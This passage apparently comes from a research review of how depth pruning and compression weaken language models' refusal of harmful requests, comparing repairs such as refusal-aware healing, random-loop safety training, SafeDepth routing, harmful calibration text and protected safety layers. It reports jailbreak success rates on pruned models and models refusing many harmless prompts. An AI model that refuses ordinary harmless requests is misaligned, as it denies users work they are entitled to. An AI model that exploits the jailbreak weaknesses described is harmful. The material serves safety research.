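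The third row has the widest gap. Its mixture gave each pool tokens in proportion to how much pruning had damaged the matching skill. The balanced safety score had fallen less than most others, so safety data received a small share of the tokens. That share was roughly 5% if pruning did similar damage on the planning prompts and the test prompts. A small share of safety data may therefore work better than a large one when the teacher refuses too much. The same rule lowered benign refusals by only one to four percentage points in the other three models, whose healed versions refused far fewer benign prompts.

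For SmolLM2, by contrast, equal pools separated unsafe from benign prompts better than a mixture that a planning program chose from short trial runs. With equal pools, the model refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of benign prompts, a gap of 0.54, which is wider than the unpruned model's 0.48. The planned mixture reduced refusal of benign prompts to 8% but also reduced refusal of unsafe prompts to 43%, leaving a gap of 0.35.

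Refusal recovered much faster than mathematics, which had regained only 15–38% of its original score after a million tokens of the same healing. The shortened models may still have recognised harmful requests, so that training only had to reconnect this recognition to the words of a refusal. Or a stock refusal may simply be easy to relearn. Matching responses against a phrase list can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also tested no jailbreaks, so the scores show at most that refusal recovered on plainly worded prompts.

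### Safety training at varying depths

A developer might instead prepare the model before anyone reduces its depth. Azizi and colleagues tried this on looped models after two run-time repairs had failed. Under their own early-stopping rules, the models used almost the same number of loops on harmful and harmless requests, with a difference of at most 0.058 of a loop. Choosing one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones also gained little, even with the correct labels. The depth needed varied from prompt to prompt.

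Standard safety training corrects the model's output after the last loop. The researchers instead picked one loop at random for each training example and corrected the output there, so the model had to learn to refuse at every depth. Both methods used the same 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Without the worked solutions, the model learned to answer everything in one line.

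The next table shows Ouro-1.4B running one of its four loops.

| Additional safety training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 40.0% | 0.264 | 27.0% |
| Last loop only | 98.3% | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.9% |
| Random loops | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.8% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated help with harmful requests. But standard training did so by making the model refuse almost everything, which left a narrower gap than no additional training. Random-loop training more than tripled that gap. The advantage held in three separate training runs, with gaps of 0.371–0.520 for random loops and 0.024–0.118 for the last loop.

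A model that refuses 58.5% of harmless prompts is still of little use. The result at two loops matters more in practice. There, the random-loop model refused 27.5% of harmless prompts, and its gap was 0.701, compared with 0.539 after standard training. At full depth, it solved 78.3% of mathematics problems in the main run, the same as the original model, but its average over three runs was 75.0%.

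Extra harmless examples in the training data reduced over-refusal at one loop a little further, by seven percentage points with ordinary instructions and by three with safe prompts that sound alarming. As with Qwen's healing, the proportion of refusals in the data may matter more than the subject of the harmless prompts.

Random-loop training also made Huginn-0125 safer at low depth. Harmful compliance stayed at or below 0.040 at every tested depth from 1 to 32 loops, whereas with standard training it reached 0.194 at four loops. However, random-loop training slightly narrowed the refusal gap from four loops upwards (0.532 against 0.570 at full depth). At one loop the gap was 0.003, so the low harmful compliance there did not come from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

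For an ordinary model, the equivalent would be to leave out a different random set of blocks for each safety example and make the permanent cut after training. Nobody appears to have measured refusal after such training. The closest experiments leave out neurons, the individual units of an MLP, instead of whole blocks. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off neurons linked to safety while the model trains on harmful prompts, and rewards it for still refusing. When such neurons were removed after training, models without this training gave 80–279 harmful answers to 313 prompts, and those with it gave 1–44.

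Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually remove safety-critical neurons during training so that other parts of the model take over refusal. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. Both methods make refusal depend less on a few components, which should also help when a cut removes one of them. But deleting a block removes thousands of neurons and all of the block's attention at once, and also damages the model's other abilities, so refusal that survives the loss of selected neurons may not survive the loss of a whole block.

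### Choosing blocks by the answers they lead to

SafeDepth, Li and Harris's method, decides whether to run each block separately for each token, rather than choosing one depth for a whole request. Its router uses the token's current vector, the block's position, and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer. As in FlexiDepth, an adapter replaces a skipped block, but the model still computes the small part of the block's attention that lets later tokens attend to the current one.

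In the first stage of training, the adapters learn to imitate the blocks they replace. The router and adapters then learn to predict text well while running fewer blocks. Nothing in this stage rewards safety, and a harmful answer alone does not show which of thousands of decisions caused it. The second stage therefore searches for the decisions responsible:

1. For a request that got an unsafe answer, the method reverses one block's decision for all prompt tokens, and the model writes a complete new answer.
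2. If the new answer is safe, the method goes back to the original decisions and reverses that block's decision for one token at a time.
3. It keeps a change only if the complete answer is safe and not degenerate. If no single change works, it tests small combinations.
4. The router learns to prefer the changes that worked over the others the method tried.

A successful change can be either skipping a block or running one. Harmless requests serve as controls to keep the router from learning to refuse everything. The model's original weights stay frozen.

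In the next table, lower is better in the first six rows and higher is better in the last two.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 9.0% | 55.4% | 25.3% |
| JailbreakBench attacks, unsafe answers | 4.5% | 41.0% | 21.0% |
| WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| HarmBench, unsafe answers | 3.8% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
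| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts refused | 21.9% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| School mathematics | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| MMLU | 67.0% | 65.5% | 58.8% |

SafeDepth gave fewer unsafe answers than FlexiDepth and refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts, so general caution cannot explain the improvement. It is still far less resistant to jailbreaks than the full model, and it lost eight points on MMLU.

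The two methods differ in their adapters, their training data and the blocks they can skip, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of learning from complete answers. Comparing SafeDepth with and without its second stage isolates this effect better. Without that stage, SafeDepth answered 46.8% of WildJailbreak requests unsafely and refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding the stage lowered these rates to 30.2% and 4.0%, but also lowered the mathematics score by about one point.

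SafeDepth keeps every block in memory, so it does not produce a smaller model. A developer could apply its method of supervision to a permanent cut by testing the deletion of several candidate sets of blocks, generating complete answers to harmful and harmless requests after each, and choosing the deletion that best preserves the refusal gap. This would extend the methods that choose blocks by measuring the effect of removal. The main uncertainty is whether a good permanent set exists, since the router can decide whether to skip a block for each token, while deletion removes the block for every token.

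### Repairs from other kinds of pruning

The method in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* removes channels, which are single columns of a weight matrix, and makes a new selection for each batch of prompts. The researchers first record how strongly each channel responds to general text, benign prompts and harmful prompts. The method then runs a small sample of each new batch through part of the model and compares the response with these records. If the batch resembles harmful prompts, the method keeps the channels most active on such prompts, up to 30% of all channels. It uses an importance score to choose which other channels to keep.

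With this protection and 30% of its channels removed, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under the same kind of pruning without the protection and 32% when the researchers removed channels at random. These figures need replication. The share of prompts that the protected model wrongly accepted at this setting is 25% in the paper's table but 22% in its text. Also, the formula for detecting harmful input, as printed, would detect safe input instead.

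A developer would need to test three changes before using this idea for depth pruning. First, the developer would have to choose what to protect before pruning, because a deleted block cannot be restored when a harmful prompt arrives. Second, the method would have to protect whole blocks, although refusal may depend on a few channels in each of many blocks. Third, it would have to identify the blocks that matter for refusal from their activity on harmful prompts, even though a block might be active merely because it processes words about weapons or fraud.

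Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by either removing half of the individual weights or storing the weights at lower precision. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. Lower precision left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Removing weights changed it more, with similarities from 0.34 to 0.90, and the best direction often came from a different block or token than in the original model.

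They conclude that this shift explains why pruned models are less safe, but their own results fit that explanation poorly. In both models, of the two main pruned versions, the one whose direction was much further from the original resisted attacks better. Some of the low cosine similarities may also arise because the search selected vectors from different positions, which need not match even in an unpruned model.

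The repair, called AIRD, takes the refusal direction from the unpruned model and adjusts the weights of one block in the pruned model so that the block's output has a slightly larger component along that direction. For Llama 2 7B pruned by weight size alone, the share of plain harmful requests that got past refusal fell by a fifth, from 60% to about 48%. The other reported reductions on plain requests ranged from 17% to 41% of the pre-repair rate. Some of these are too small in absolute terms to interpret. In one version of Llama 3 8B, the rate was already 1% on 100 prompts, so an 18% reduction is a fraction of one answer.

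Scores on five multiple-choice tests hardly changed after the repair, but none of them measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. This gap matters because adding a refusal direction to one-loop Ouro models raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts about equally in two of three cases.

AIRD would be easy to try after a typical similarity-based cut because the original directions in these two Llama models come from blocks 14 and 12, which such cuts usually keep. However, a stronger signal may do little if the cut removed the blocks that use it. A test would need to compare repaired and unrepaired versions of the same shortened model on harmful prompts, harmless prompts that sound alarming, and jailbreaks, and count broken answers separately.

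Another approach is to restore some of what pruning removed. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restores a very small share of the pruned weights in vision-language models, choosing attention heads and neurons that matter for safety. The depth-pruning equivalent, restoring one deleted block, seems worth trying even though it gives up part of the saving. In one FlexiDepth test, restoring a single skipped block more than halved unsafe answers.

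### Adding harmful prompts to the calibration text

If the calibration text contains no harmful requests, a natural remedy is to add some. No published experiment appears to have compared how harmful and ordinary calibration text affect refusal after depth pruning, but Chhabra and Khalili made this comparison for pruning individual weights. Their harmful text paired AdvBench prompts with refusals from Llama 2, and their ordinary text was a set of instructions without safety-related prompts. They tested the models on 100 other AdvBench prompts, with and without added text designed to defeat refusal.

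| Model | Calibration text | Plain requests not refused | Requests with added attack text not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unpruned | 16% | 9% |
| | Harmful | 17% | 13% |
| | Ordinary | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Unpruned | 1% | 1% |
| | Harmful | 1% | 4% |
| | Ordinary | 4% | 13% |

Calibrating on harmful text preserved much more resistance to the attacks than calibrating on ordinary text, but made little difference on plain requests. It lowered the average score on five ordinary benchmarks by less than two points. The test favoured harmful text, though, because the calibration and test prompts came from the same repetitive set.

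A pruning method can also use harmful prompts to find and remove weights that support unsafe answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) used this approach to raise a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. That result alone does not show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), a pruned vision-language model became safer as the calibration set grew to about 64 examples, then gradually became less safe as the set grew to 512.

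These gains may not carry over to Block Influence. The weight-pruning method that Chhabra and Khalili used multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input, so harmful text can directly raise the scores of the weights it activates. Block Influence gives each block one score, averaged over all tokens, and similarity rankings have changed little between ordinary texts. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* applied ShortGPT to Qwen3 8B with three ordinary calibration sets, and safety scores after recovery training ranged only from 53.7 to 54.5.

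The four models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned also lost much of their refusal behavior, even though the calibration data included some safety text. There is no version calibrated without that text to compare against, so it is unclear whether the text helped.

Ranking blocks on harmful requests instead of ordinary text can help preserve refusal only if it changes which blocks are removed. A developer can check this with little compute by running the ranking on both kinds of text. If both rankings select the same blocks, the shortened models will be identical. If they select different blocks, the developer needs to compare how the two models handle requests they should refuse.

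### Barring the refusal band from removal

The other direct remedy is to locate a model's safety layers and prevent the pruning method from removing them. There appears to be no published test of this either. The nearest evidence is the fine-tuning experiment in which Li, Yao and colleagues froze the safety layers but removed none of the later blocks.

A rule against deleting safety layers would not change many similarity-based cuts. For example, a developer might protect blocks 6–14, the safety layers of Llama 2 7B. The ShortGPT ranking in *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) starts with blocks 25, 24, 26 and 27, and the first protected block it lists is block 13, in sixteenth place. The developer could delete fifteen blocks in this order before the rule made a difference.

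Llama 3.2 1B lost most of its refusal gap and FlexiDepth lost much of its resistance to jailbreaks, even though both kept their early and middle blocks. These results suggest that keeping those blocks is not enough to preserve refusal, although Llama's very small size and FlexiDepth's trained adapters may have contributed to the losses.

The best evidence for the rule comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues, who found that almost none of the later blocks contributed to refusing plain harmful prompts. FlexiDepth's results partly support this, because the model still handled most direct requests safely. Protecting early blocks might therefore preserve refusal of openly harmful requests in larger Llama models but leave the models easier to trick.

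The rule would matter more for methods that do delete blocks in the band. Shortened LLaMA removed blocks 8–12 of Llama 3.1 8B, so a ban would force it to delete five others. Those might be blocks that read the refusal signal or blocks whose loss would harm general ability more. A ban also requires knowing where the band is, and the evidence for Qwen models is much less consistent than for Llama. Even a correctly located band may not work as a unit, since *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that blocks can strengthen or weaken one another's effect on refusal.

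Healing the model by training it on ordinary text can itself weaken refusal, so a developer might freeze the safety layers during healing as well as keep them in the model. But they may need to adjust to the removal of nearby layers, in which case freezing them would slow recovery.

To test the rule, a developer should start with a pruning method that normally removes part of the band, then compare refusal with and without the rule, both before and after identical healing. A rule that improves refusal only before healing would be of little use. If a probe can still detect harmful requests from the activations of the model that keeps the band, but the model answers them, the developer should protect some of the later blocks too.
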